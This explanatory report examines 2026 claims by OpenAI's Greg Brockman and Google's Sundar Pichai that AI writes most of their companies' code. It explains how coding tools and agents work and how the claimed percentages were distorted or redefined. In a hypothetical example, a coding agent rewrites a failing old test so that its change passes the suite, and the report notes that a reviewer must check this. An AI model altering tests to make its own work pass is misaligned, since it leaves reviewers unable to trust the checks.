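# AI-written code at OpenAI and Google in 2026: what was claimed and what the evidence shows

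## How AI tools write code and how code reaches users

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it (Kanchwala, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told startup founders that agentic coding tools, which carry out whole programming tasks, had gone from writing 20% of "your code" to 80% during December 2025 (transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, 2026).

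The numbers drew attention partly because they had risen quickly. Pichai also said that Google engineers now supervise teams of automated workers, which Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) described as even more startling. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) described Brockman's figure as remarkable but ambiguous.

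Each figure is an AI code share, the percentage of a body of new code that somebody counts as AI-generated. Interpreting one requires some knowledge of how AI tools "write" code and what happens to that code before it reaches customers.

### From a request to a live system

Engineers write a program as text in a programming language. This text is called source code, and they keep it in a shared collection of files called the codebase. An engineer usually edits a private copy rather than the version customers are using, then submits a change, which is a set of edits to be included in the codebase. A change is called a pull request on GitHub, a popular site for hosting code. Google's engineers call it a changelist, or CL, a term 404 Media (2026) found in jokes the engineers posted on an internal message board.

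Suppose an online shop emails its customers discount codes such as SPRING10. Some customers accidentally copy a space after the code. The checkout page then rejects it because the software treats the space as part of the code. Customers complain, and the support staff pass the complaint to the engineers.

Before anyone edits a file, someone has to decide what the shop wants. Removing stray spaces is an easy decision, but whether the checkout should also accept "spring10" in lowercase is harder, since the marketing department may have issued two codes that differ only in their capitals. An AI tool can help by drafting a description of the task, listing unusual cases or building a rough version for people to try. In *The New Software Lifecycle*, a commentary on a Google white paper he co-wrote, Osmani (2026) describes this stage as a conversation that produces a specification (a precise statement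 of what the software should do) and a first prototype at the same time. A person still has to ask the marketing department what it has promised customers, because the codebase doesn't record that.

Next, the engineer finds the function (a named block of code that does one job) that looks up discount codes, and adds one line that trims spaces from both ends of whatever the customer typed. In the programming language Python, the line is `code = code.strip()`. An AI tool can write part of that line, write all of it, or both find the right place for it and write it.

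The engineer then tests the fix. She can try it by hand, but she will usually also write an automatic check that runs the function on SPRING10 followed by a space and confirms that it gives the discount. This check joins the test suite, a set of checks that code must pass, each comparing the program's behavior with an expected result. The whole suite runs whenever someone submits a change, so it can catch a repair to discount codes that breaks gift cards. A pass means that the program gave the expected results in the cases the suite covers. AI tools can write tests, and many can also run them, read the error messages and revise the code. In a large codebase, the change must also get through a build, in which other programs turn the source code into something a machine can run.

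In code review, someone other than the author reads the change and approves it or sends it back. The reviewer checks that the code does what was requested and that the next engineer can follow it. She may also know things that the change doesn't show. At the shop, she might remember that the phone app has a separate copy of the discount check, which the author did not change. AI tools can also comment on changes, and Osmani counts code review among the routine jobs that a team can hand to a small, cheap model. But Pichai said that engineers approve the code at Google.

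Once the reviewer approves, the author merges the change, which means adding it to the shared codebase. If a colleague has meanwhile merged edits to the same lines, the result is a merge conflict, and someone has to choose one version or combine them. Andrew Ambrosino, who works on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, leaves this to an automation. In Every's podcast transcript *How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*, he says it runs every hour or two, resolving conflicts and repairing failed builds so that his pull requests are ready to merge when he is. Brockman also said in his talk that OpenAI still makes sure a human is responsible for all the code it merges, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026).

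The shop's customers still see the old checkout page until the team deploys the new one, which means installing it in production, the live system and data that customers use. Many teams deploy to a small fraction of customers first, watch for errors, and restore the old version if something goes wrong. A person usually chooses when to deploy and watches the results, but an AI tool with the necessary permissions can run the same commands. Osmani describes a Google product, Agents CLI, that lets an engineer ask in plain language for a customer-support program and have a coding tool write, test and deploy it. In production, a faulty version can charge customers the wrong price, and a wrong command can erase their orders.

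### Code completion, chat and coding agents

AI tools for programmers arrived in roughly three generations. All of them use large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and code to produce a plausible continuation of the text they are given. Osmani's timeline starts with autocomplete around 2021, followed by chat and then by autonomous agents around 2025 and 2026. Each generation kept the earlier ones' abilities, so an engineer today can use all three kinds of tool. The shop's discount code shows how they differ.

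Code completion suggests the next characters or lines while a person types. The engineer has already read the complaint, guessed the cause and found the right function. When she types `code = code.`, the word `strip()` appears in gray after the cursor, and she presses a key to accept it. The tool bases this suggestion on the text around the cursor and doesn't run any code. She tests the line herself, perhaps accepting a few more suggestions as she writes the test.

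With chat, she copies the whole function into a conversation window and describes the complaint in English. The model returns a rewritten function and a paragraph of explanation. If the new version trims the spaces but also converts everything to capitals, which she did not ask for, she deletes that part before pasting the rest into her file. She then runs the tests. If one fails, she copies the error message into the conversation and gets another version. The model has only the text she pastes, and she has to move its code into the codebase herself. The phone app's copy of the discount check stays broken unless she thinks to fix it too.

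A coding agent takes a task, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it judges the task done. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes such an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model can output requests to use tools, such as opening a file, replacing lines, running tests or looking something up in the documentation. Ordinary software carries out each request and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next request. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal or meets some stopping condition, such as a limit on the number of steps. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) contrasts agents with code completion in similar terms, and adds that agents can break a complex goal into parts themselves.

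At the shop, the engineer now types a two-sentence request, saying that discount codes fail when customers paste them with a space at the end and asking the agent to fix this and add a test. The agent searches the codebase and finds one check in the website and another in the phone app. It edits both, writes a test and runs the suite. One old test fails because it checks that the checkout rejects a code with a space after it. The agent rewrites that test to match the new behavior, runs the suite again, sees every test pass and opens a pull request with a title and a description. The engineer may have been away the whole time. When she returns, she has to review the finished change and find out whether somebody had a good reason for the old test.

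Agents also take on much larger jobs. Brockman told the founders about an engineer at OpenAI who had written a design document for a complicated optimization. The engineer expected the work to occupy his team for the following week. He gave the document to a model and went to bed. Overnight the model wrote the code, ran it, found it slow, used a profiler to measure where the time was going, and revised the code several times until it ran fast.

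In a talk at the 2025 AI Engineer conference, Hou, of the team behind Google's coding product Antigravity, said the generations came in this order because models became good at short completions first, then at chat and then at working as agents. Osmani defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", meaning everything around the model, including its instructions, its tools and the sandbox, a sealed-off space where its commands can do little damage. Building an agent therefore takes more than a better model. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) recounts how the software company Zup, which already had an AI coding assistant, considered in early 2024 letting it edit files and run commands. That would have meant substantially changing nearly every part of the product, so two developers built a separate agent instead.

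Completion, chat and agents can all produce the same line in the shop's codebase, `code = code.strip()`, and people might describe it as "written by AI" in each case. With completion, the engineer diagnosed the fault, found where to fix it and began the line, and the tool supplied the last seven characters. With chat, the model wrote the function, and she decided what to show it and how much of its answer to keep. With the agent, the model wrote all the code, including the test, and the description of the change. She made the request and, if she was careful, read the result closely. A later reader can't tell from the line itself which method produced it. A longer change often mixes all three, along with lines that a person typed unaided.

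There are many coding agents on the market; *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of their use on GitHub, lists more than two dozen AI coding tools. The ones that matter most for the claims of Google and OpenAI are these:

- Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. Engineers use it through a desktop app, through an extension to their code editor, or in a terminal, the plain window in which programmers type commands.
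- Jetski is Google's internal AI coding tool, built for the company's own staff. Antigravity, which Google (2025) introduced to outside developers that November, lets agents plan, carry out and check tasks across an editor, a terminal and a web browser.
- Claude Code is the coding agent of Anthropic, a rival AI company, and works directly in the developer's terminal.

### The parts of an engineer's job

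The fix to the discount code was one line, plus a test. Most of the effort went into work other than writing code, which is common in software engineering. An engineer may spend a morning working out a change that takes a minute to type.

Deciding what to build includes deciding what to leave alone. A shop with a hundred complaints and four engineers has to choose among them, and it might do better to drop discount codes and lower its prices. Design, also called architecture, is the choice of how the parts of a system fit together. If the shop's website and phone app each keep their own copy of the discount check, every repair to it has to be made twice. Osmani calls architecture the "most stubbornly human phase" of the work. His example is the choice between consistency and availability, which is whether every customer should always see the same up-to-date information even if the system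 must sometimes refuse to answer. A bank and a photo-sharing site would choose differently, for business reasons that are not fully available to a model. In his account, the engineer makes such decisions and writes them down, and an agent then carries them out.

Engineers spend more of their day on review as agents write more of the code, because they now read their own agents' changes as well as their colleagues'. Osmani describes writing code as becoming a kind of reviewing.

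Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves. The customer who complained said only that her code did not work, and someone had to discover that the space was the cause. AI tools can also search for bugs that nobody has reported. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told Every that several times a day he has Codex pick a random file, look for a subtle bug and fix it. He said that most of the bugs it finds are in code that seldom runs, but that they are real and he would never have found them himself.

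Operations is the work of keeping the live system running, such as watching error reports, adding computers before a busy weekend, and fixing the checkout when it stops taking payments in the middle of the night. Some of Ambrosino's colleagues give part of this work to Codex too. An automation reviews the changes they made the day before, checks the systems that monitor the running software, and tries to release a fix before anyone notices the bug. Old code also needs maintenance. Companies often leave parts of a codebase untouched for years because only the people who wrote them understood them. Osmani thinks maintenance is the most underrated use of agents, which can read and modernize such code.

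## What Greg Brockman said about 20% and 80%

Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) describes a conference that the venture capital firm held in San Francisco on April 20, 2026, for more than 150 founders and researchers. Alfred Lin, a partner at the firm, interviewed Brockman on stage there. About seven minutes in, Lin asked what startups should do when the models they build on keep improving, and whether a company founded today would have to rebuild its product in two years or be overtaken by OpenAI.

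Brockman advised the founders to "lean in" because the tools had become so useful, and gave December as his example. He told them, "I think that we went from these agentic coding tools being like ..." He said the tools had gone from a sideshow to the main thing a programmer does. He expected the same change this year in all the work people do with computers.

In this passage of the transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, Brockman was giving business advice and estimating as he went. He began with "I think", and by "your code" he meant the code of whoever was listening. He didn't cite a count from any company, codebase or group of programmers. Lin doesn't seem to have taken the answer as a description of OpenAI, since he next asked how OpenAI uses Codex differently from everyone outside the company.

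### How "your code" became OpenAI's code

Sequoia put the video on YouTube on April 30, and press reports began the same day. The Next Web ran the headline that AI was writing 80% of "the company's code" and repeated the claim in its opening, crediting Business Insider. It also dated the talk to that Thursday, when the video came out, but the conference had taken place ten days earlier. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus then repeated the headline in his newsletter post *A model that produces code which compiles and passes the tests*.

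Other outlets changed different parts of the remark. JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* stayed closest to it, reporting a rise in the share of "developer code" within a single month, but its quotation starts at "We went" and so omits "I think". Sequoia's own description of the video, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, says the tools were writing 20% of your code "last December" and are writing 80% now, which turns a change within one month into one over more than four months. TelecomLive's *OpenAI president says AI now writes up to 80% of code* made both errors, reporting that AI had written about 20% of "the code base" around December and that its share had jumped since.

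OpenAI could confirm or refute a claim about its own codebase from its own records, but a claim about programmers in general would need a survey or data from many companies. The timing also matters, because a jump during December would suggest that the models released in late 2025 caused it, while a rise that took until April may be due in large part to models released in the first months of 2026.

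### What he said about OpenAI's own code

Brockman discussed OpenAI's code in April 2026 on the podcast The Knowledge Project. The episode listing, Parrish's *OpenAI Co-Founder* (2026), gives a publication date of April 22 and includes a chapter of about three minutes titled "How Much of OpenAI's Code is Written by AI?" The podcast's page, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, quotes him as answering that "it's hard to know what percent is not".

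Brockman may have meant that AI writes nearly all the code, leaving too little human-written code to find. In that case, the 80% in the headlines was too low for OpenAI. Or he may have meant that people and models now work so closely on the same code that nobody can separate their contributions, as when an engineer starts a line and a completion tool finishes it. The Next Web preferred an explanation of the second kind, in which AI has some part in most of the work. But it used the remark to interpret the 80% figure, which Brockman had given in answer to a different question about different people's code.

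Some of Brockman's colleagues had been less cautious. In January, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that AI wrote 100% of their code. People who have stopped typing code are more likely to post about it than people who haven't. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, also estimated the share for the rest of Anthropic, at "pretty much 100%", but his estimate did not cover OpenAI.

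Brockman had also used the numbers 20 and 80 in early April, in an interview for the Big Technology podcast. In the edited transcript, Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, the host asks what happened in December 2025, when people came to trust AI to keep coding for hours. Brockman answers that new models went from being able to do "like 20% of your tasks to like 80%". These percentages describe the share of tasks the models could do, and people often don't use a model for everything it can do.

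Suppose an engineer at the online shop has ten tasks this week, and a coding agent could do eight of them. She is still getting used to it and hands over four. One of the four is a new page for gift cards, which needs a lot of code, so the agent writes 900 of the 1,000 lines she merges. The agent could do 80% of her tasks, did 40% of them, and wrote 90% of her code. Knowing one of these percentages isn't enough to work out the others, and none of them is much of a guide to the shop's other engineers.

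| Occasion | Whose work | What he was estimating | His figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Technology, early April 2026 | "your tasks" | tasks that models are able to do | 20%, rising to 80% |
| AI Ascent, April 20 | "your code" | code that agentic tools write | 20%, rising to 80% |
| The Knowledge Project, published April 22 | OpenAI's | code that AI writes | none |

### What changed in December 2025

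Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, had described almost the same switch three months before Brockman's talk. In a January 26 post on X, quoted by Peerlist, he wrote that in November he had done about 80% of his coding by hand with autocomplete and 20% with agents. In December it was 80% agents and 20% "edits+touchups". In October he had said that agents "just don't work", according to The Decoder. He now called the change the biggest in his roughly two decades of programming, and admitted that telling a model in English what to write "hurts the ego a bit".

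Andrej Karpathy later gave an example, reported in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. He asked an agent for a dashboard that would analyze video. The agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into and delivered a finished result. He said this would have taken him a weekend three months earlier, and he credited better models that could also stay on a task for longer.

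Karpathy's account is useful evidence because he had left OpenAI, had publicly dismissed agents shortly before, and was writing what Peerlist presents as field notes on Anthropic's Claude Code. But he was estimating the habits of one unusually skilled programmer. His numbers match Brockman's, but they don't amount to a second measurement. Karpathy's post circulated widely in January and he also spoke at AI Ascent, so Brockman may have picked up a ratio that people in the field were already using. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, addyo suspected that the switch applied more to new or personal projects than to old codebases, where most companies' engineers spend their time.

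Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, both close to the switch. Nolan reported that Cherny announced in late January that AI had written all his code for more than two months. Cherny named Opus 4.5 as the model. By his account, then, he stopped writing code himself at about the time the model came out.

In the interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman mostly credited better base models. A base model comes from the first and largest stage of training, and later stages build on it. He also described an effort that began around the middle of 2025. OpenAI's models had been winning programming competitions but had little exposure to the messy codebases that companies have. A team looked for the gaps, gathered training data and built environments where a model could practice ordinary software engineering, including being "interrupted in weird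 ways".

Brockman thought the improvement was partly gradual, pointing out that the tools had started at 20% rather than zero and had improved with each release. A gradual improvement could still have changed people's habits suddenly. When an agent fails half the time, checking and repairing its work may take longer than doing the job by hand. Once it fails only occasionally, an engineer has reason to hand over most of her work at once. If this happened, people's use of agents jumped more than the agents' abilities did.

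Brockman offered one test as evidence of a change in December. For years he had been asking models to build a website that had taken him months to make when he was learning to code. During 2025 it took about four hours and several prompts to get it right, but in December a model did it from a single prompt. Reusing the same request makes this a fairer comparison than most anecdotes. Still, only he judged the results, and a small website with no existing code to fit into is the easy case that addyo had in mind.

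### The engineer with the design document

Brockman's best-known example, the systems engineer who went to bed and woke to a finished optimization, is weaker evidence about December because he was making a different point when he told it, roughly a minute before the remark about 20% and 80%. He had asked whether anyone in the room felt better at writing software than GPT-5.4, and the reply was "writing kernels", the low-level routines that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. He said OpenAI was seeing massive gains even there, and told the story to show it.

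Brockman said the engineer had got no value from GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 or 5.3. *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* therefore places the engineer's change of mind some time in 2026, after the month when the share of "your code" supposedly reached 80%. The story suggests that agents became useful at different times for different kinds of programming, with low-level systems work among the last. If so, the average share across all programmers would have risen more slowly than Karpathy's did.

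The result is also impressive, if it happened as he told it, after four disappointing models. Brockman didn't say how much faster the finished system ran, what faults the team found when they read the code, or whether it went into production. The Next Web wrote that the model had brought the system "to production quality", but in Kantrowitz's transcript, Brockman says only that it was exactly what the engineer had been hoping to produce.

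### Who answers for the code at OpenAI

In a February 2026 post, Brockman set out rules for AI-written code at OpenAI. A human has to be accountable for any code the company merges, and reviewers must not lower their standards because an AI wrote it. He repeated the accountability rule at AI Ascent, according to Business Insider.

He gave Kantrowitz his reasons. If your agent breaks a website and a user suffers, he said, the fault is yours and not the agent's. He compared using agents to hiring a general contractor to build a house. The owner can leave many details to the contractor, but she should care when one is wrong, and she should let go of details only as she comes to trust the work. Kantrowitz reminded him that he had spoken of losing one's "pulse on the problem" while directing a huge fleet of agents. Brockman replied that he had not meant this was desirable. In his view, chief executives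 who get too far from the details get poor results, and so do engineers who do the same with agents.

A rule like this makes clear whom to ask when something goes wrong, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the code closely beforehand, because an engineer can put her name to a change after an hour's study or a glance. The rule about review goes further, but outsiders can't see whether reviewers follow it when agents send them several times as much code.

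In September, Brockman described a case in which OpenAI's staff deliberately put off reading a model's work. He told the story in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, while discussing the design of Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed for running AI models. With about a month left before a deadline, one of the company's models had produced an optimization that the team knew to be correct. They chose to spend the month using the model to look for more optimizations instead of working out exactly what it had done. When they later read the work, they found a number of improvements that had been on their own list but that they would never have got to.

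Chip designers rely heavily on verification, in which software checks that a circuit does what its specification requires, so the team could know that the design was correct before they understood it. Brockman said that OpenAI writes its hardware designs specifically to allow this. A checkout page seldom has such a complete check and usually has only a test suite covering the cases that somebody thought of. Brockman told Stratechery that code nobody has fully inspected is acceptable in some areas if there are sufficient guardrails, but that a human must still understand the system and feel accountable for it. This is more permissive than it first sounds, since a person can understand what a system does without having read all its code. How permissive it is depends on which areas OpenAI includes, and Brockman described only the chip.

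Brockman gave no new percentage for OpenAI's code in the interview. He said that coding had changed significantly over the year, and that engineers were becoming managers who supply the vision, judgment and feedback while agents handle the syntax. He also said that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems, where they used Astra, then its newest model, to find weaknesses in the running software and help repair them. Over the year, staff had painstakingly written "skills", instructions that showed the models how OpenAI does things. By his account, some of these now made Astra perform worse because it could find better approaches than the ones they described.

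### What an executive's word is worth

Brockman knows this work better than most executives do. He was an engineer long before he was a manager, and he told Kantrowitz that he had spent most of the previous 18 months on the computing infrastructure for training OpenAI's models. The Next Web, citing his own account and a profile in TIME, wrote that he spends about 80% of his working time coding. By September he was talking to Stratechery about how to move a team forward when "you yourself are not hands on keyboard". He must learn about other people's use of agents largely from what they tell him, and engineers who have had a striking success have more reason to tell the president about it.

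Brockman also had a commercial interest in the claim. At the start of the Sequoia interview, he described OpenAI's business as buying, renting and building computing power and reselling it at a margin. A founder whose agents write 80% of her code buys much more computing power than one whose agents write 20%. In the same answer in which he gave the two percentages, he promoted new features of Codex, including Chronicle, which monitors what a user does on the computer and keeps a memory of it. The Next Web added that OpenAI had raised $122 billion in 2026 and was aiming to go public at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion.

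This is a good reason to distrust his exact numbers but not to dismiss the shift he described, since Karpathy reported a similar change while using a competitor's product. Brockman also volunteered things that don't help sales. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had fallen behind on making its models useful in real codebases, that it still had work to do on front-end code (the part of a program that users see), and that AI struggles with some basic tasks that people can do. In September he said that AI always takes "a little bit longer than you expect" to master a new kind of work.

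The missing method is a more serious problem. Brockman has not said whose code he meant, what counts as written by an agent, or how anyone arrived at 20% for the beginning of December. At AI Ascent he also said the world was "about 80% of the way" to artificial general intelligence, AI that could do almost any intellectual task, and nobody has a way to measure that. He probably meant "most of it" in both cases. OpenAI keeps its own codebase and runs the agent, so it could publish the share of merged lines that came from Codex in each month from November 2025 to January 2026, along with its rule for counting lines that a person later edited.

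## Google's published figures from 2024 to 2026

Google's executives gave percentages for their own company's code, mostly on earnings calls or in prepared announcements, which makes their figures firmer than Brockman's estimate about "your code". In October 2024 Pichai told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, and 18 months later he put the share at 75%.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Figure | How the speaker described it |
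|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pichai, earnings call | more than 25% | new code "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers" |
| April 2025 | Pichai, earnings call | "well over 30%" | submitted code in which people had accepted AI suggestions |
| June 2025 | Pichai, Lex Fridman's podcast | about 30% | code that uses AI-generated suggestions |
| Late 2025 | Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief | "nearly half" | Google's code |
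| February 2026 | Ashkenazi | about 50% | Google's code |
| April 22, 2026 | Pichai, post on Google's blog | 75% | new code "AI-generated and approved by engineers" |
| October 2026 | Pichai, Big Technology podcast | none | a number that had become "meaningless" |

The AI-written share rose by five points or a little more in the first six months, by nearly 20 in the next six, and by about 25 in the six after that, from half in autumn 2025 to 75% in April 2026. The 75% was rounded up slightly. Pichai said "nearly 75%" at Google's Cloud Next conference on the day of the post, and Capacity reported it that way.

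These figures all refer to new code. The headline of McKenna's (2024) Fortune article on the first figure, *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, left out the word "new". Google has been adding to its codebase since the 1990s, so a quarter of the code added recently is a far smaller share of the whole.

Google also published the share of its code written by AI without the total amount of code. Suppose the online shop's engineers merge 1,000 lines a month and AI writes 250 of them. If AI's share rises to 75%, the total may still be 1,000 lines, with engineers typing 250 instead of 750, which saves them some typing. Or the engineers may still type 750 lines while agents write 2,250, which triples the amount of code that reviewers must read and perhaps the amount that the shop must maintain.

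### Whether the percentages count the same thing

Pichai used similar wording for the first and last figures in the series. In both October 2024 and April 2026, he spoke of new code that AI generates and engineers accept.

In 2025, Pichai described the number more loosely. On the April call, he said the earlier 25% figure was the share of submitted code that involved people accepting AI suggestions. Two months later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that around 30% of code used AI-generated suggestions "or whatever it is". Storyboard18 reported this as 30% of code that "involves AI assistance".

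These descriptions can give very different results. If AI wrote 20 lines of a 100-line change, a count of AI-generated code would include only those 20 lines, while a count of AI-assisted changes would include all 100. If Google used the broader count in 2025 and the narrower one in 2026, the real rise was steeper than the published one. If it did the reverse, the real rise was less steep.

Google probably has one internal number, which Pichai described casually when speaking without a script. He used both descriptions for the same 25%, and "or whatever it is" doesn't sound like he was announcing a new definition. However, none of the statements included a counting rule or a notice that the rule had changed. Google's engineers have published a formula for counting AI-written code, but the executives didn't say whether their figures came from it.

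Even a stable label wouldn't make Google's figures comparable across years, because the tools changed so much. In 2024 most AI code came from completion, where software can record each suggestion a person accepts and each character they type. An agent edits whole files while nobody is typing. To include an agent's work, Google would have had to extend a rule made for completion. It could, for example, count every line in an agent's change, or subtract the lines that an engineer later rewrote.

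Semafor called the timeline "pretty impossible to fact-check", and outsiders have no access to the codebase or the logs. It is still easy to believe that AI's share rose, because Karpathy and others described the same move toward agents over the same winter, and a change in counting would have to be very large to produce a rise from 25% to 75% by itself. But these figures aren't enough to establish whether the share exactly tripled.

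### What Pichai meant by "truly agentic workflows"

After giving the 75% figure in the April post, Pichai said that Google was shifting to "truly agentic workflows", in which engineers were "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces" (quoted in Keegan, *🤖 75%*). His example was a complex code migration, which he said had gone six times faster than it could have a year earlier.

In other words, an engineer hands out several jobs at once and supervises the results. At the shop, she might ask one agent to move the discount check into a single shared function, another to update the website and the phone app to use it, and a third to write tests for both. She reads their reports, settles any conflicts between them and decides what to merge. PPC Land covered an interview after Google's developer conference in May in which Pichai said such agents need to be able to reason, use tools and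 write code. He thought these three abilities together were close to a complete set of building blocks.

Pichai wrote that Google was "now shifting" to this way of working, so the 75% can't be read as the share of code that autonomous agents wrote. It presumably also includes a good deal of code from autocomplete and chat, but he didn't give the proportions. A company could report 75% whether its engineers mostly accepted autocomplete suggestions or mostly delegated work to agents.

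"Fully autonomous" is also an odd description of these agents. They may work alone between the request and the finished change, but by Pichai's account an engineer still has to approve the result.

### What "approved by engineers" promises

If Pichai's statement is accurate, someone at Google accepted the AI-generated code before it counted as new code. That gives the company a person to ask when the code fails, much as Brockman's rule does at OpenAI. Requiring acceptance also affects the percentage. If an agent writes five versions of a function and an engineer approves one, the other four presumably don't count as new code.

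In 2024 Pichai said that engineers "reviewed and accepted" the code, but in 2026 he said only that they approved it. He did not say how closely they read it. Several outlets still reported that people reviewed the code, including Capacity and The Decoder, whose summary HumanProgress quotes. Google may well have meant nothing by the change of verb, since approval is normally the last step of a review, but an engineer can approve code after only a brief look.

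He also didn't say who approves the code. When an agent writes a change, the engineer who assigned the task could count as its author, in which case a colleague must read the code too. She could instead count as the agent's reviewer, so that the same person requests the code and approves it. At the shop, the second arrangement would remove from the review the colleague who remembered that the phone app had its own copy of the discount check.

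Nor does approval mean that the code works. Engineers approved faulty changes long before AI wrote any of them.

### The admission of July 2026

*Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier* (Southern, 2026) reports that, three months after the post, Pichai named coding as an area where Google needed to improve. He was speaking on the July earnings call of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also said the company needed Gemini 4, its next family of models, to reach the next frontier. An earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was still delayed. *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he conceded the point about coding but denied that Google was losing the AI race.

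He had little need to volunteer a weakness that day. *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue had grown 82% in a year. He had also announced the 75% figure, and his admission deserves more trust than a boast because it does nothing for sales.

The two statements are compatible because the AI code share depends on how much engineers use a tool, not on how it compares with competitors' tools. If Google's in-house tool, Jetski, is adequate for most tasks, engineers there may let it write most of their code even if another company's agent would need fewer corrections. A company can also raise the share by telling its engineers to use AI more. The 75% is therefore poor evidence that Google's coding models were among the best in April, and by July Pichai was saying that they needed work.

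Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 as a model for "real-world coding", office work and defense against cyberattacks (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). It became generally available on October 13, when Kavukcuoglu published a second post.

### Why Pichai gave up the percentage

In October 2026, Pichai declined to give a new figure in an interview with Kantrowitz on the Big Technology podcast. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026), published on the Brazilian site Google Discovery, reports his view that measuring AI-written code no longer made sense at Google, and adds that the company now tracks productivity and quality. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) dates the interview to October 20. Brockman had talked about 20% and 80% of tasks on the same podcast in April.

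Kantrowitz had asked him to update the old figure of 25%. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) quotes his reply that the number "in our world today is like meaningless", because AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google touches.

This argument is reasonable for AI-assisted code, because once AI assists with every change, the share stays at 100% and managers learn nothing from it. It is less convincing for the 75%, which Pichai had presented as the share of code that AI generated, because that share could still change and Google could presumably still calculate it. His answer resembles Brockman's remark that it's hard to know what percentage of OpenAI's code AI did not write. Both men shifted from how much code AI produced to how much it assisted with, and neither gave a number.

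He had already told Fridman in 2025 that the more important question was how much AI had increased the company's engineering velocity, meaning how fast its engineers get work done. He estimated the increase at 10%, when the AI code share was about 30%.

The figure is still cited publicly, though he is no longer interested in it. On October 21, a day after the interview, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still presented the April number as the share of Google's new code generated by AI.

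### Submissions and rollbacks

Instead of the percentage, Pichai gave two measurements from the four weeks after Google's engineers began using Argon. *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 每经网, reports that code submissions had risen 30% and the rollback rate had fallen by about a third. A rollback undoes a merged change, usually because it broke something. 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈* gives the same figures but writes that "code sales" rose 30%, which must be a slip for submissions.

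The reports count the four weeks from Argon's launch, but four weeks before October 20 was September 22, eight days before Google announced the model and three weeks before its general release. The period most likely began when Google gave Argon to its own developers. 龙 quotes Pichai as saying that the company saw a steep change after that, and that the model solved problems earlier ones could not.

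Together, the two measurements are more informative than the AI code share, because a team that ships more bad code will usually have more rollbacks. Suppose that before Argon, engineers submitted 1,000 changes in a month and rolled back 30, a rate of 3%. With 30% more submissions and a rate one-third lower, they would submit 1,300 changes and roll back 26, slightly fewer than before. However, Dominguez describes a one-third decrease in rollbacks, which could mean the count instead of the rate. In that case, they would roll back 20 of the 1,300, and the rate would have fallen by almost half.

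Four weeks is a short time for judging rollbacks. Some faults appear only at the end of a month or with an unusual customer, and engineers have had less time to find faults in last week's changes than in those from the summer. Google could correct for this by comparing changes of the same age, but Pichai didn't say whether it had. He also didn't describe a comparison group of engineers who worked without the new model. People also tend to try harder with a new tool. According to Dominguez, Google's engineers used the new model on complex projects, some involving millions of lines of code, so the mix of work changed along with the model.

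Engineers can also improve both numbers without improving the software. When a change breaks the checkout, the team can roll it back or leave it in place and submit a repair. The repair adds one to submissions and nothing to rollbacks. If agents have made repairs quick to write, engineers may now choose them more often. Agents may also split a job into several small changes where a person would have submitted a single large one. Pichai may still be right that people were writing code more productively and better, but outsiders can't check this unless Google publishes the number of faults that reached customers.

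### How other companies count

Other companies have published percentages that look comparable to Google's, but most of them count something else.

| Company | Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20% to 30% | code in the company's repositories (its stored codebases) that software wrote, as its chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated |
| Meta | target for mid-2026 | 65% of engineers | engineers who use AI for more than 75% of the code they submit |
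| Snap | April 2026 | more than 65% | new code that AI generates |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | "pretty much 100%" | code across the company that AI writes, as Cherny estimated |

Snap's description is the closest to Google's. Nadella was talking about code in the repositories, without limiting it to new code, and his number is a year older than the 75%. Cherny was estimating a figure for his colleagues' work, which he doesn't do himself.

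Semafor wrote that Meta was aiming at levels similar to Google's, but Meta's target is a percentage of engineers, not of code. If all its engineers submitted equal amounts of code, 65% of them used AI for just over 75% of theirs, and the rest used no AI, Meta would meet its target with AI involved in about 49% of its code (0.65 × 0.75). If the remaining engineers used AI for half of their code, the total would be about 66%. The phrase "use AI for" is also closer to the loose wording of Pichai's 2025 interviews than to "AI-generated".

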